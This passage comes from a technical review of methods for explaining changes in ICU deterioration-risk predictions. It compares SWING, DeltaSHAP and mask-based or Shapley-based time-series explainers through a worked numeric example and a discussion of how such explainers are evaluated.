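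A method that explains the output of f can usually explain the output of g, because g is also a function of a table of numbers. Kim and colleagues adapted 14 existing methods. For ten of them, including WinIT and feature occlusion, they only had to replace f with g. FIT already compares two predictions, so they applied it to f directly.

For the patient whose heart-rate score has stayed at 1 long enough for the risk to settle at 0.269, feature occlusion sets the previous hour's score to 0, which now changes both predictions. The earlier one falls to 0.119 and the later one to 0.182, so g rises from 0 to 0.063. The original reading therefore slightly reduced the change in risk, because its influence was fading.

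Setting the latest score to 0, however, lowers only the later prediction, so the latest heart rate keeps the importance of 0.150 it had without the wrapper. The wrapper corrects the credit given to older measurements, but the credit given to the newest ones still depends entirely on the reference value.

The framework also needs a rule for which output to explain. By default, Kim and colleagues choose the class whose probability has risen the most. If the outcome is yes/no and the patient's risk of deterioration has fallen, that class is "no deterioration", so positive attributions mark values that made a good outcome more likely. For "positive" to always mean "raised the risk", a display has to fix the class in advance or reverse the signs in these cases. The calculations below always use the risk of deterioration.

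If an attribution method is linear, one can skip the wrapper and subtract the attributions for the earlier prediction from those for the later one. A method is linear if its attributions for a difference between two functions equal the difference between its attributions for each. Integrated gradients is linear if the baseline stays the same. Software can then calculate each hour's attributions once and reuse them for any pair of hours. Wang subtracted SHAP contributions in the same way to explain changes in the wind-turbine forecasts.

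Subtraction can fail badly for methods that aren't linear. Dynamask, for example, searches separately for the values that matter to each prediction. When Kim and colleagues subtracted its results at two successive hours and removed the 50 highest-ranked values one by one, the prediction change shifted by a total of only 0.00014. When they applied Dynamask to g instead, the total shift was 0.0117.

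### New values, delayed effects and departures

The wrapper shows its full value with methods that satisfy completeness. Let φ(T) stand for a value's attribution in the prediction at time T. The attributions at T2 add up to f(T2) minus the baseline's risk, and those at T1 add up to f(T1) minus the baseline's risk. If both use the same baseline, its risk cancels when one subtracts them. Sorting the remaining terms by the rows they belong to gives the decomposition theorem of Kim and colleagues:

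f(T2) − f(T1) = Σ_new φ(T2) + Σ_shared [φ(T2) − φ(T1)] − Σ_old φ(T1)

The first sum covers values that have arrived since T1. The middle sum covers values in both windows and measures their delayed effects, meaning how much their contributions have grown or shrunk. The last sum removes the contributions of values that have left the window. These are the three ways a prediction can change while the model stays the same. DeltaSHAP covers only the first, the arrival of new values.

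A two-hour window in the running example involves all three. When the window moves from hours 1–2 to hours 2–3, the risk falls from 0.731 to 0.438. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give the following parts.

| Part of the change | Measurement | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| New value | Heart rate, hour 3 | +0.142 |
| Delayed effect | Heart rate, hour 2 | −0.150 |
| Delayed effect | Blood pressure, hour 2 | −0.200 |
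| Departure | Heart rate, hour 1 | −0.085 |
| Total | | −0.293 |

The hour-2 blood pressure gets a negative number because its contribution shrank from 0.342 to 0.142. The contribution is still positive, so the negative number does not mean that the drop in blood pressure lowered the risk. The new, normal reading gets no share of the change because its score of 0 equals the baseline. DeltaSHAP would instead assign the negative number to the new reading, which is probably the clearer way to describe a recovery to someone at the bedside.

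### What a zero baseline does to heart rate

Between hours 1 and 2, the predicted risk rises from 0.119 to 0.731, with all hours still in the window. Subtracting the zero-baseline attributions gives 0.256 to the new heart rate, 0.342 to the new blood pressure and 0.014 to the heart rate from hour 1. These add up to 0.612, the full change, so they include the 0.063 that was missing before. But heart rate receives 0.270, or 44% of the change, compared with 18% of DeltaSHAP's total.

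One reason is that the baseline counts the whole heart-rate score of 1.5 as new. The score was already 1 an hour earlier, so only a third of it is new. The unchanged two thirds account for 0.171 of the 0.256.

The heart rate reading from hour 1 gains 0.014 of credit, even though its contribution to the hidden state has halved from 1 to 0.5. At hour 1, integrated gradients assigned 0.072 of risk to each unit of the hidden state. At hour 2, the drop in blood pressure has moved the model onto the steep part of the sigmoid, which raises the average slope along the path from the baseline to 0.171 per unit. Half a unit therefore receives more credit than a full unit did at hour 1.

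The patient whose risk has settled at 0.269 shows the first problem on its own. Every hour, the newest heart rate reading receives +0.111 and the older readings together receive −0.111. These add up to zero, as they should, but a screen that highlighted the largest attribution would report a contribution from heart rate every hour even though the risk wasn't changing.

Forward-filled values have the same problem. In the earlier case where nobody measures anything at hour 3 and the risk rises to 0.924, subtraction gives +0.319 to the copied blood pressure and −0.182 to the real reading it came from. Kim and colleagues motivate their framework partly with such cases, arguing that explanations of changes put less emphasis on filled-in values, but subtraction alone does not achieve that with a zero baseline.

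Summing each feature's attributions over all hours avoids reporting opposing attributions for a reading and its copy, but the sum no longer shows which reading mattered. In the forward-filled case, blood pressure then receives +0.136 and heart rate +0.057. The settled patient's heart rate receives zero.

### SWING: the patient's recent past as the baseline

SWING, short for Shifted Window Integrated Gradients, replaces the zero baseline with the patient's own recent data. A straight path from zero to the actual record shrinks every value in the window by the same proportion. Kim and colleagues note in their conference slides that this can produce records unlike any the model saw in training. They argue that the most realistic baseline for a window is the window that ended an hour earlier.

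For larger gaps, even a straight line between two real windows can pass through unrealistic records. SWING therefore moves through every window in between. It gets from the window ending at hour 9 to the one ending at hour 16 in seven straight segments, one for each hour. Halfway along a segment, each row is the average of two successive hours, which is usually plausible for a vital sign but less so for a yes/no input. For example, the MIMIC-III model's inputs represent the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, as a set of yes/no columns, one for each possible score. If a patient's score has just changed, the halfway point has a value of 0.5 in both the old score's column and the new score's column.

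The new baseline creates a difficulty. If the later prediction uses the window before T2 and the earlier prediction uses the window before T1, the baselines' risks no longer cancel. The subtracted attributions then add up to

[f(T2) − f(T2−1)] − [f(T1) − f(T1−1)]

which is the difference between two hourly changes. If a patient's risk rose steadily by one percentage point an hour for a day, these attributions would add up to zero.

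Kim and colleagues solve this by using both baselines for both predictions. This makes four paths, one from each baseline to each of the two windows. SWING averages the two paths that end at the later window and subtracts the average of the two that end at the earlier one. Along any path, integrated gradients add up to the difference between the risks at its ends. If r1 and r2 are the risks for the two baseline windows, completeness therefore follows in one line:

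½[(f(T2) − r1) + (f(T2) − r2)] − ½[(f(T1) − r1) + (f(T1) − r2)] = f(T2) − f(T1)

Swapping the windows T1 and T2 also reverses the sign of every attribution without changing its size.

A computer has to approximate each path with a finite number of points. Kim and colleagues use 50. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, used 65 in their own version, which they built to monitor data centres. When they calculated attributions at every step in tests on simulated temperature data, the sum of the attributions differed from the actual change in the predicted probability of a fault by less than 0.0001 on average.

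### From one hour to the next

When T2 comes one hour after T1, the window before T2 is the window at T1. The path from that baseline to the window at T1 therefore has zero length and contributes nothing, which leaves three paths.

For hour 2 of the running example, suppose the look-back window is three hours long and all scores before hour 1 were zero. The table labels each window by its last hour.

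| Path | Weight | Heart rate, hour 1 | Heart rate, hour 2 | Blood pressure, hour 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 2 | +½ | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.408 | 0.684 |
| 1 → 2 | +½ | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.408 | 0.612 |
| 0 → 1 | −½ | 0.072 | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 1 → 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SWING | | 0.066 | 0.138 | 0.408 | 0.612 |

The segment from window 0 to window 1 appears twice, once with a positive weight and once with a negative one, but the two do not cancel completely. On this segment, the heart-rate score in the window's last row rises from 0 to 1. That row stands for hour 2 if the path ends at window 2 and for hour 1 if it ends at window 1, so SWING moves half of the 0.072 from the hour-1 reading to the hour-2 reading.

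This follows from aligning attributions by the actual time of each measurement. Rajkumar and colleagues state that they place each set of attributions on a common timeline before subtracting, because subtracting row by row would mix measurements from different hours. Subtracting row by row would also cancel the repeated segment and reduce SWING to ordinary integrated gradients from the previous window to the current one, with the attributions in the second row of the table. That single path is already complete when the two predictions are an hour apart.

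The transfer of credit between hours can matter. Suppose again that nobody measures anything at hour 3 and the risk rises from 0.731 to 0.924. The single path from the previous window sensibly assigns exactly zero to the copied values and +0.129 to the real blood-pressure reading. SWING assigns +0.204 to the copied blood pressure and −0.075 to the real reading, because it moves half of the previous hour's credit onto the new row. In this example, the published formula has the problem with copies that Kim and colleagues set out to avoid, although less severely than zero-baseline subtraction.

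Adding up each feature's credit across the hours removes the transfer, since SWING only moves credit between readings of the same feature. These totals are easier to compare across methods.

| Method | Hour 2: heart rate | Hour 2: blood pressure | Hour 3: heart rate | Hour 3: blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | +0.098 | +0.451 | −0.083 | −0.341 |
| Zero-baseline integrated gradients, subtracted | +0.270 | +0.342 | −0.040 | −0.191 |
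| SWING | +0.204 | +0.408 | 0.000 | −0.231 |

In this model, SWING divides each change in risk in proportion to the change in each input's contribution to the hidden state. Between hours 1 and 2, heart rate's contribution grows from 1 to 2 and blood pressure's from 0 to 2, so they receive one third and two thirds of the rise. Between hours 2 and 3, heart rate's contribution stays at 2 because a new fast reading offsets the fading of the earlier ones. Blood pressure's contribution falls from 2 to 1, so it receives the entire change.

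A nurse who has just seen the patient's heart rate fall may still wonder why heart rate gets zero. DeltaSHAP gives it −0.083 because the predicted risk would have been higher if the heart rate had stayed high. DeltaSHAP's comparison seems more natural for deciding whether the latest readings are good news, while SWING's is a better fit for accounting for the change in the displayed risk.

### Removing parts of SWING

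Kim and colleagues tested versions of SWING without some of its parts on the MIMIC-III decompensation task, with an LSTM as the monitoring model. For each version, they removed the 50 highest-ranked values one by one and added up how far the prediction change moved, then did the same with the 50 lowest-ranked values. A good ranking should give a large total for the highest-ranked values and a small one for the lowest-ranked. The table gives both totals in thousandths.

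| Version | Highest-ranked removed (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWING | 41.1 | 60.3 |
| Without dual paths | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| Without past baseline | 40.6 | 80.6 |
| Without past baseline or route through real windows | 45.8 | 104.1 |
| Baseline at the same hour | 33.8 | 82.3 |
| Baseline 3 hours earlier | 42.0 | 68.5 |
| Baseline 10 hours earlier | 41.0 | 76.6 |

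Full SWING is clearly best at identifying values that don't matter, but not at identifying those that do. Dropping the dual paths, so that each prediction uses only its own baseline, raised the first score from 41.1 to 55.0 and improved the three related measures of the highest-ranked values. Kim and colleagues describe this as a small loss in exchange for better results on the lowest-ranked values, but full SWING's first score is about a quarter lower than that of the version without dual paths.

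Without dual paths, the attributions add up to the difference between two hourly changes instead of the change from T1 to T2. This version can still score well because the test uses only the ranking of the values, not their total. Completeness makes a list of attributions easier to read, but it evidently does not guarantee that the most influential measurements are at the top.

SWING without the past baseline or the route is essentially zero-baseline integrated gradients with subtraction. It too did slightly better than full SWING on the highest-ranked values and far worse on the lowest-ranked. The ablation in the paper's first version does not test the past baseline with straight lines in place of the route, so it does not show how much the route contributes by itself.

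A baseline one hour back gave the best result for the lowest-ranked values. Moving the baseline further back made little difference for the highest-ranked values. The same-hour version, which uses the windows at T1 and T2 as each other's baselines, did worst on the highest-ranked values.

All these figures come from predictions 24 hours apart. With that gap, the longest path has 25 segments, and straight lines between windows may well pass through unrealistic records. When predictions are an hour apart, only one path has more than one segment and another has zero length, so the ablation provides little evidence about which parts of SWING matter for hourly updates.

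## How do explainers of whole sequences differ, and can they explain a change?

Researchers designed most whole-sequence explainers to score the values in a recorded series, such as a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, rather than to explain changes in predicted risk. The way a method calculates its scores determines whether a hospital could run it every hour and subtract one hour's scores from the next hour's to explain a change.

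### Dynamask: a search for the values that matter

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask. A mask is a table of the same shape as the patient's record, with a number m between 0 and 1 for each value x. The method blends each value with a replacement:

m x + (1 − m) μ

Here μ is the average of the same feature over the surrounding hours. A value stays as it is when m = 1 and is replaced by μ when m = 0. Other versions replace the value with a blur over neighbouring hours or an average of past values only.

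An optimisation algorithm then looks for the mask that minimises

L_error + λ_a L_area + λ_c L_jump

The error term measures how far the prediction for the blended record is from the original prediction. The user chooses the fraction a of values to highlight, and the area term penalises the distance between the mask's sorted entries and a list in which that fraction are ones and the rest zeros. The jump term adds up the differences between each feature's mask entries at successive hours, which discourages explanations that change abruptly from one hour to the next. The weights λ_a and λ_c set how much each penalty counts.

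All mask entries start at 0.5, and the search typically takes 1,000 steps. The weight of the area term grows during the search, so the algorithm first finds the influential values and then pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar want nearly binary masks because they are easier to read. By their measure, a mask with ten entries of 0.5 contains about as much information as one with three entries of 0.9 and seven zeros, but only the second shows which values matter most. Users who do not know which fraction to choose can fit masks of several sizes and keep the smallest one that reproduces the prediction closely enough.

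For ICU data, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a reversed version, which looks for the 10% of values whose replacement changes the prediction most. At hour 3 of the running example, the patient's average scores are 1.17 for heart rate and 0.33 for blood pressure. Replacing the blood-pressure drop of hour 2 with the average lowers the risk from 0.500 to 0.339, and replacing the normal reading of hour 3 raises it to 0.661. Both changes are 0.161, so a mask limited to one value could mark either. A mask limited to two values would still not mark both, because replacing both leaves the risk at exactly 0.500. Staff who want to know why the risk has fallen need to see the drop and the recovery together.

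FIT's State test treats only observations that change the label as important. When Leung and colleagues ran it, Dynamask did much better than integrated gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a similar dataset but treated the feature that determines the label as important at every time step. In their test, the two methods had similar AUPRCs, 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients.

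### Better replacements: ExtrMask and ContraLSP

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objected that local averages suit images better than time series, where patterns can repeat over long periods. If a series has regular spikes, replacing one with an average produces an unusual gap, and the model's reaction to the gap may make an unimportant spike look important. Enguehard's method, ExtrMask, therefore trains a neural network to produce the replacements while it fits the mask. It minimises

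λ_1 ‖m‖ + λ_2 ‖NN(x)‖ + L_error

where NN(x) is the network's output and ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. Without the second term, the network could simply copy the record, and the mask could then label every value unimportant without changing the prediction. The first term takes over the job of Dynamask's area term, so users don't have to choose a fraction.

The learned replacements may account for only a small part of the method's advantage over Dynamask. When Enguehard replaced the network's output with zeros, the method kept most of that advantage on MIMIC-III. Zero is the population average in these data, whereas Dynamask uses the patient's own average. Enguehard suggests that many measurements barely vary within a patient, so replacing them with the patient's own average removes little information. Similarly, in the running example, replacing all six scores with the patient's averages moves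 the hour-3 risk only from 0.500 to 0.552.

ContraLSP, introduced by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, replaces a patient's values with ones that resemble those of a different kind of patient. They argue that zeros and averages can produce records unlike any real one, while blurred or learned replacements can stay so close to the original that they still reveal the outcome. They group the replacement series into clusters and train the network to move each one towards series from another cluster, so a patient in shock might receive values typical of a stable patient.

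ContraLSP also changes the mask. Each entry is a gate,

m = min(1, max(0, μ′ + ε))

where μ′ is an adjustable number and ε is random noise during training. A penalty on the expected number of open gates keeps the explanation short, and a further network smooths the gates over time. On the State data, removing the smoothing lowered ContraLSP's precision from 0.90 to 0.77, while removing the training towards other clusters lowered it only to 0.88.

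None of the three mask methods shows whether a value raised or lowered the risk, and their scores do not add up to the prediction. Enguehard calls the lack of direction an inherent limitation and notes that fixing it would be valuable in healthcare. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) found in *TIMING* that ExtrMask and ContraLSP tend to give zero importance to values that count against the prediction, which are the signs of recovery in a patient whose risk is high but falling.

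### Surrogate models: TimeX and TimeX++

Mask methods start a new search for every record. TimeX and TimeX++ instead train a second model, a surrogate, that learns to produce explanations for many records. As Kim and colleagues describe it, TimeX includes the training loss

(1/N²) Σ_(i,j) [D(z_i, z_j) − D(z_i^E, z_j^E)]²

where z_i is the monitoring model's internal representation of record i, z_i^E is the surrogate's representation of the explained version, and D measures similarity. If the monitoring model treats two patients as similar, the surrogate should treat their explanations as similar too.

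*TimeX++* (2024) builds on the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little of the input as possible while preserving what determines the output. A network selects the values to keep, and the method builds a new series around them. This series is meant to resemble the training data and to get the same label from the monitoring model as the original. Like mask scores, the method's scores don't show whether a value raised or lowered the predicted risk, and they don't add up to a fixed total.

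A later extension, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), adds counterfactual explanations, which are altered series that would lead to a different prediction. These could show staff how the patient's record would look if the risk were low. But explaining a change requires comparing the patient's current record with the same patient's record from an hour earlier, not with an artificial one.

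### TIMING: integrated gradients with parts of the record left in place

TIMING, which shares two authors with DeltaSHAP and *Delta-XAI*, keeps the positive and negative signs of integrated gradients' scores. Integrated gradients usually follows a path from a zero baseline, along which the relationships between measurements never change. To vary them, TIMING leaves randomly chosen stretches at their real values and shrinks only the rest toward zero. A value's score is its average over the random choices in which it was shrunk. The default settings use 50 stretches of 10 to 48 hours.

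Because of this, the method does not satisfy completeness, as Jang and colleagues prove. At hour 2 of the running example, with each feature's scores treated as one stretch, each feature receives 0.342 if both shrink. If only one shrinks while the other keeps its real values, the one that shrinks receives 0.462. When the three possible choices are equally likely, each feature averages 0.402. The total is 0.804, more than the entire risk of 0.731.

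TIMING's advantage over ordinary integrated gradients varies by dataset. In a test that removes values one at a time from MIMIC-III records, TIMING scored 0.366 and integrated gradients scored 0.342, with standard errors of 0.021. On data from industrial boilers, TIMING scored about twice as high as integrated gradients.

### TimeSHAP: Shapley values for features, hours and single values

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extended Shapley values to recurrent networks to explain a bank's fraud model. It can replace a whole feature, a whole time step or a single cell of the record with averages from the training data. The signed scores add up to the model's output for the record minus its output for an entirely average record.

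With 48 time steps there are about 280 trillion combinations, so TimeSHAP samples up to 32,000 of them. It also merges old events into one group if their joint contribution is below a threshold. In the fraud data, merging reduced the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. Merging made the results more stable, but their standard deviation over ten runs was still about as large as their mean.

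The running example has only three hours, so each hour's contribution can be calculated exactly. If zero is the average value of each score, hour 1 contributes 0.037 to the hour-3 risk, hour 2 contributes 0.264 and hour 3 contributes 0.151. All three numbers are positive, as they are with integrated gradients at hour 3, so none of them accounts for the fall in risk.

### When subtracting two explanations works

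To explain the fall, one can calculate the same values for the hour-2 prediction and subtract them.

| Scores from | Contribution to hour-2 risk | Contribution to hour-3 risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0.069 | 0.037 | −0.031 |
| Hour 2 | 0.615 | 0.264 | −0.351 |
| Hour 3 | – | 0.151 | +0.151 |
| Total | 0.684 | 0.453 | −0.231 |

Apart from rounding, the differences add up to the change in the prediction. They also show clearly that the influence of the first two hours has faded and that the new heart rate has partly made up for it. Subtraction works here because Shapley values, like integrated gradients, meet the conditions of Kim and colleagues' decomposition theorem when the baseline stays the same.

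TimeSHAP's shortcuts can distort a comparison between two hours. Each run may merge a different set of old events, and random errors that are tolerable in one explanation can be larger than a small difference between two. Using the same groups and the same sampled combinations at both hours should help. TIMING also needs the same random stretches at both hours, and even then the differences between its explanations may not add up to the change in risk.

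*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to ICU patients by explaining each prediction from the data available at that time. One would need these explanations to explain a change in risk by subtraction, but each describes only the level of risk at one moment.

### Why it fails for masks

Suppose a mask can keep only two values and replaces the others with zeros. At hour 2 of the running example, the best choice is that hour's heart rate and blood-pressure drop, which supply 3.5 of the 4 units in the hidden state. At hour 3, the best choice is the new heart rate and the hour-2 blood-pressure drop. Subtracting the first mask from the second gives +1 for the new heart rate, −1 for the hour-2 heart rate and 0 for the blood-pressure drop. The blood-pressure drop gets 0 even though its contribution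 to the hidden state halved from 2 units to 1, which accounts for the whole decrease in the state.

The mask doesn't show this because a value important enough to keep at both hours has an entry of 1 both times, however much its influence has changed. The entry for a value near the cut-off can also jump from 0 to 1 because of a tiny change elsewhere in the record. The sum of the differences between the two masks doesn't measure the change in risk either. If both masks highlight the same fraction of equally long windows, that sum is about zero whether the risk has risen by 60 percentage points or stayed the same.

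This fits the poor result that Kim and colleagues got when they subtracted Dynamask's scores on MIMIC-III. They also measured the correlation between the size of a value's score and the effect of removing that value. It was −0.19 for subtraction, so larger scores tended to go with smaller effects. Explaining the difference directly raised it only to 0.04, so the size of a score was still almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

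### Credit for values that nobody measured

A single-step explanation can also give most of the credit to forward-filled values. In the earlier case where nobody measures anything at hour 3, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assign 0.558 of the total 0.877, or 64%, to the two copied scores. A mask limited to two values would keep these two copies.

This is faithful to the model, which responds more strongly to the latest row. But a nurse would look for two new measurements that don't exist. When scores are additive, software can add each copy's score to that of the measurement it repeats. Blood pressure at hour 2 would then get 0.478 and heart rate at hour 2 would get 0.359. This doesn't work for a mask, because adding two entries of 1 has no clear meaning.

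Recent values also dominate in real records. In Enguehard's forward-filled ICU data, the average importance assigned by ExtrMask rose towards the end of the 48 hours. Hiding the last 12 hours made the model predict survival for every patient it had previously predicted would die. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that importance was concentrated on late values, and attributed this to the short memory of recurrent networks. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) padded the input so that the same data appeared at different places in the window, and found that the latest time steps mattered most. In hourly monitoring, every measurement moves back one row with each update, so its importance score can shrink even if nothing has happened to the patient.

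### When the level of risk is the better question

A doctor who takes over a patient in the morning may first want to know why the risk is high, whether or not it changed in the last hour. An explanation limited to the newest event can miss the reason, as it would have in one of Bento and colleagues' fraud cases. The model gave a sequence of 286 events a score of 0.84, but the latest transaction contributed only 0.001. A change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and then transactions followed the change, which is a typical pattern of account theft.

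Whole-sequence methods can also help with patterns that no single value shows, such as the steady fall in blood pressure that WinIT can miss. Dynamask evaluates the readings together, and its jump penalty makes it more likely to highlight them as one block.

After the event, developers can check a model by combining explanations from many records, and they do not need an answer within the hour. TimeSHAP showed that the fraud model relied heavily on clients' age, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients. Enguehard averaged ExtrMask's scores over patients and found that blood pressure, breathing rate and three laboratory results mattered most.

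### Running after every new measurement

All of these methods can explain a prediction while the patient is still in the ICU, because they need only the input that the monitoring model used for it. But Dynamask needs the finished series to cover the predictions for all hours with a single mask, and such a mask cannot show which prediction a value affected.

| Method | Shows direction | Scores add up | Needed for each update |
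|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | No | No | A new search with the model's gradients |
| ExtrMask, ContraLSP | No | No | A new mask search, plus a network for replacements |
| TimeX, TimeX++ | No | No | A trained surrogate |
| TIMING | Yes | No | Gradients along one path |
| TimeSHAP | Yes | Yes | Up to 32,000 sampled combinations |

Most explainers of whole sequences are fast enough for hourly updates. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method took 3.58 seconds to fit a mask for one ICU patient, so a ward with 20 patients would need a little over a minute. Trying several mask sizes multiplies that time. TIMING took about 0.04 seconds per patient.

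Access to the model can be a bigger obstacle. Masks and TIMING need gradients, and TimeX needs the model's internal representations. TimeSHAP needs only predictions, so a hospital could use it with a model bought from a vendor. If the hospital retrains its monitoring model, it also has to retrain any surrogate. To explain changes, Kim and colleagues had to train TimeX and TimeX++ on differences between the model's representations at two time steps instead of on single records.

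## How is an explanation of a change tested when the right answer is unknown?

At hour 2 of the running example, DeltaSHAP attributes 18% of the total to heart rate, SWING 33% and zero-baseline integrated gradients 44%. Researchers can't use the patient's chart to check which split is right, because attributions describe the model, and a neural network has no built-in record of why its prediction changed. They therefore test explainers indirectly. They either build artificial data in which they know what causes each change, or remove the values an explainer ranks highest from real records and measure how the model's prediction changes.

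### Looking for a planted cause

On artificial datasets such as Spike and State, the main measure is AUPRC. It combines precision, the share of marked observations that are correct, with recall, the share of correct observations that the explainer marks, over all cut-offs. Mean rank, a simpler measure, is the average position of the correct observations when each series is sorted by score.

Leung and colleagues prefer these measures to the more familiar AUC because correct observations are so rare. A Spike series has 240 observations, and only one is correct. If an explainer ranks the correct observation fourth, the AUC is still 0.987, but the AUPRC drops to 0.125.

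Tied scores can distort both measures. Suppose an explainer gives a score of 1 to ten observations, including the only correct one, and 0 to all others. Marking the ten gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Software usually starts the precision-recall curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and if it joins the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.55. An explainer that puts the correct observation in second place, with no ties, gets 0.25. Without straight lines between points, the ten-way tie scores 0.1 and second place scores 0.5, which is much more sensible.

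This matters for Dynamask, whose search pushes scores towards 0 or 1 and so produces many ties. Leung and colleagues calculated the results on State both ways.

| Method | AUPRC, straight lines | AUPRC, no interpolation | Mean rank, ties get best rank | Mean rank, ties get average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.278 | 0.038 | 79.9 | 179.8 |
| WinIT | 0.260 | 0.260 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| FIT | 0.230 | 0.194 | 116.1 | 116.4 |

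Dynamask ranks first or a distant third depending on a convention unrelated to time series. Its AUPRC of 0.503 on Spike looks like an artefact of the same convention, since a tied top group with a precision of only 0.006 would produce that number.

### Did the model learn the planted rule?

A planted cause is the right answer only if the model uses it, and Jang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that it does. High accuracy suggests that the model uses the planted cause but does not prove it, because a model can reach the right label through another cue. For example, a network can detect kidney injury from blood urea nitrogen instead of creatinine.

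Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the two kinds of test on the same data. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a shift in level, at a random place in a noisy series of 150 steps. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. Most of their classifiers were more than 90% accurate. They measured how well each explanation located the pattern and how much further the model's confidence fell when they removed the highest-ranked values instead of the lowest-ranked.

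The correlation between the two results ranged from only −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class, although a good explanation would be expected to do well on both. Explanations located the pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but the removal test favoured the other class in six of the eight.

Part of the disagreement may come from the answer key. When a series shifted to a higher level for a while, the explainers tended to mark the points where the level changed rather than the whole stretch. A classifier may well need only those points, but the answer key includes the whole stretch, so the rest is scored as missed. Baer and colleagues tested only single-variable series and three general-purpose explainers, none of which explained a change in prediction, so the size of the mismatch may differ for patient monitoring.

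Jang and colleagues found a similar conflict on Switch-Feature. ContraLSP recovered far more of the planted features than TIMING, scoring 0.851 against 0.434 on a measure of recall. But removing the values TIMING ranked highest changed the model's predictions more, by 0.208 against 0.158 for ContraLSP. They take this as a sign that ContraLSP describes how the data arose better than how the model works. The conflict may also arise because the removal test covered only the top 10% of values, so finding the rest did not improve the score.

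### Removing values from real records

The right explanation is unknown for real patients, so the main option is to remove the inputs an explanation ranks highly and measure how the model's predictions change. The tests of FIT and WinIT on ICU records mostly report this change as the drop in the model's AUC. AUC depends on whether patients lived or died, so it partly tests the model rather than the explanation. If the model has learned a misleading pattern, a faithful explainer will rank that pattern highly, and removing it can improve the predictions. AUC also depends only on the order of patients by predicted risk, so it stays the same if a removal lowers every patient's predicted risk by ten percentage points.

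For DeltaSHAP, Kim and colleagues use the absolute change in AUC, averaged over successive removals. But a removal that improves the model then counts as much as one that harms it. Leung and colleagues also measure how far the predictions move, which does not require labels.

Leung and colleagues compared three masking rules, which determine how many later values a test removes along with the chosen one:

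- END, the rule from the FIT tests, overwrites the chosen value and all later values of that feature with the last value before it.
- STD does the same but stops once the real value has moved more than one standard deviation away from the chosen value.
- STD-BAL applies STD down the ranking until it has masked a fixed number of values, so every explainer loses about the same amount of data.

Suppose a patient's blood-pressure score over ten hours is 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If an explainer selects hour 4, END overwrites seven values with 0 and STD overwrites three. If it selects hour 6, END copies the hour-5 score of 2 into every remaining hour. The patient then appears to have low blood pressure until the end of the record, so a step intended to remove a bad reading raises the predicted risk. STD overwrites only hour 6, with the same value, so the record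 does not change.

END therefore penalises gradient methods, which tend to choose late hours, and their ranking against FIT and the occlusion methods changes under STD and STD-BAL. WinIT ranked first under all three rules, which is stronger evidence for it than ranking first under one.

STD-BAL is also biased. A lactate result that forward-filling has copied for 20 hours counts as 20 of the values an explainer may remove, while a brief spike in heart rate counts as one. An explainer that correctly picks the lactate can therefore remove fewer distinct pieces of information. Leung and colleagues recommend reporting results under several rules.

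### When opposite effects cancel

Removing all the chosen values at once creates a further problem, because some raise the risk and others lower it, so their effects can cancel out. For example, a patient might have a predicted risk of 0.45, where a high lactate adds 0.30, good oxygen saturation subtracts 0.30 and a slight fever adds 0.05. For simplicity, the effects in this example do not depend on one another.

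Explainer A correctly ranks lactate first, oxygen second and temperature third. Explainer B puts temperature ahead of oxygen. When the test removes an explainer's top two features together, the risk stays at 0.45 for A's choice but falls to 0.10 for B's, so the test scores B higher even though its ranking is worse.

This is why Jang and colleagues introduced the one-by-one removal that the SWING ablation also uses. They call the sum of the steps cumulative prediction difference:

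CPD = |g(X_0) − g(X_1)| + |g(X_1) − g(X_2)| + … + |g(X_(K−1)) − g(X_K)|

where X_k is the record without its k highest-ranked values and g is the output being explained. Cumulative prediction preservation, CPP, is the same sum for the lowest-ranked values, and should be low. (The published formulas add up the steps over all classes, which doubles the amounts for a model that outputs both the risk and its complement. The examples here count only the risk.)

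| Test | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after removing the top two together | 0 | 0.35 |
| CPD for the top two | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| CPP for the bottom one | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The cancellation affects real comparisons too. Jang and colleagues ranked one set of integrated-gradients attributions for MIMIC-III mortality predictions in two ways. Removing the 10% of values with the largest absolute attributions left 97.4% of the model's yes/no predictions unchanged. Removing the top 10% by signed attribution, which all pushed the prediction in the same direction, left only 85.5% unchanged. By that measure, the signed ranking beat every other method in the comparison, including ExtrMask at 93.0%. By CPD, it did worse than the absolute ranking (0.248 against 0.342). Earlier tests may therefore have favoured explainers that pick values pushing in one direction.

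### Order, time and size

CPD has a weakness when all effects point the same way, because the steps then add up to the total shift in any order. At hour 2 of the running example, replacing the blood-pressure score with its previous value lowers the risk from 0.731 to 0.269, and then replacing the heart-rate score lowers it to 0.182. The two drops add up to a CPD of 0.549. Replacing the heart-rate score first gives drops of 0.109 and 0.440, which add up to the same CPD. Removing both values therefore doesn't show which explainer ranked them correctly.

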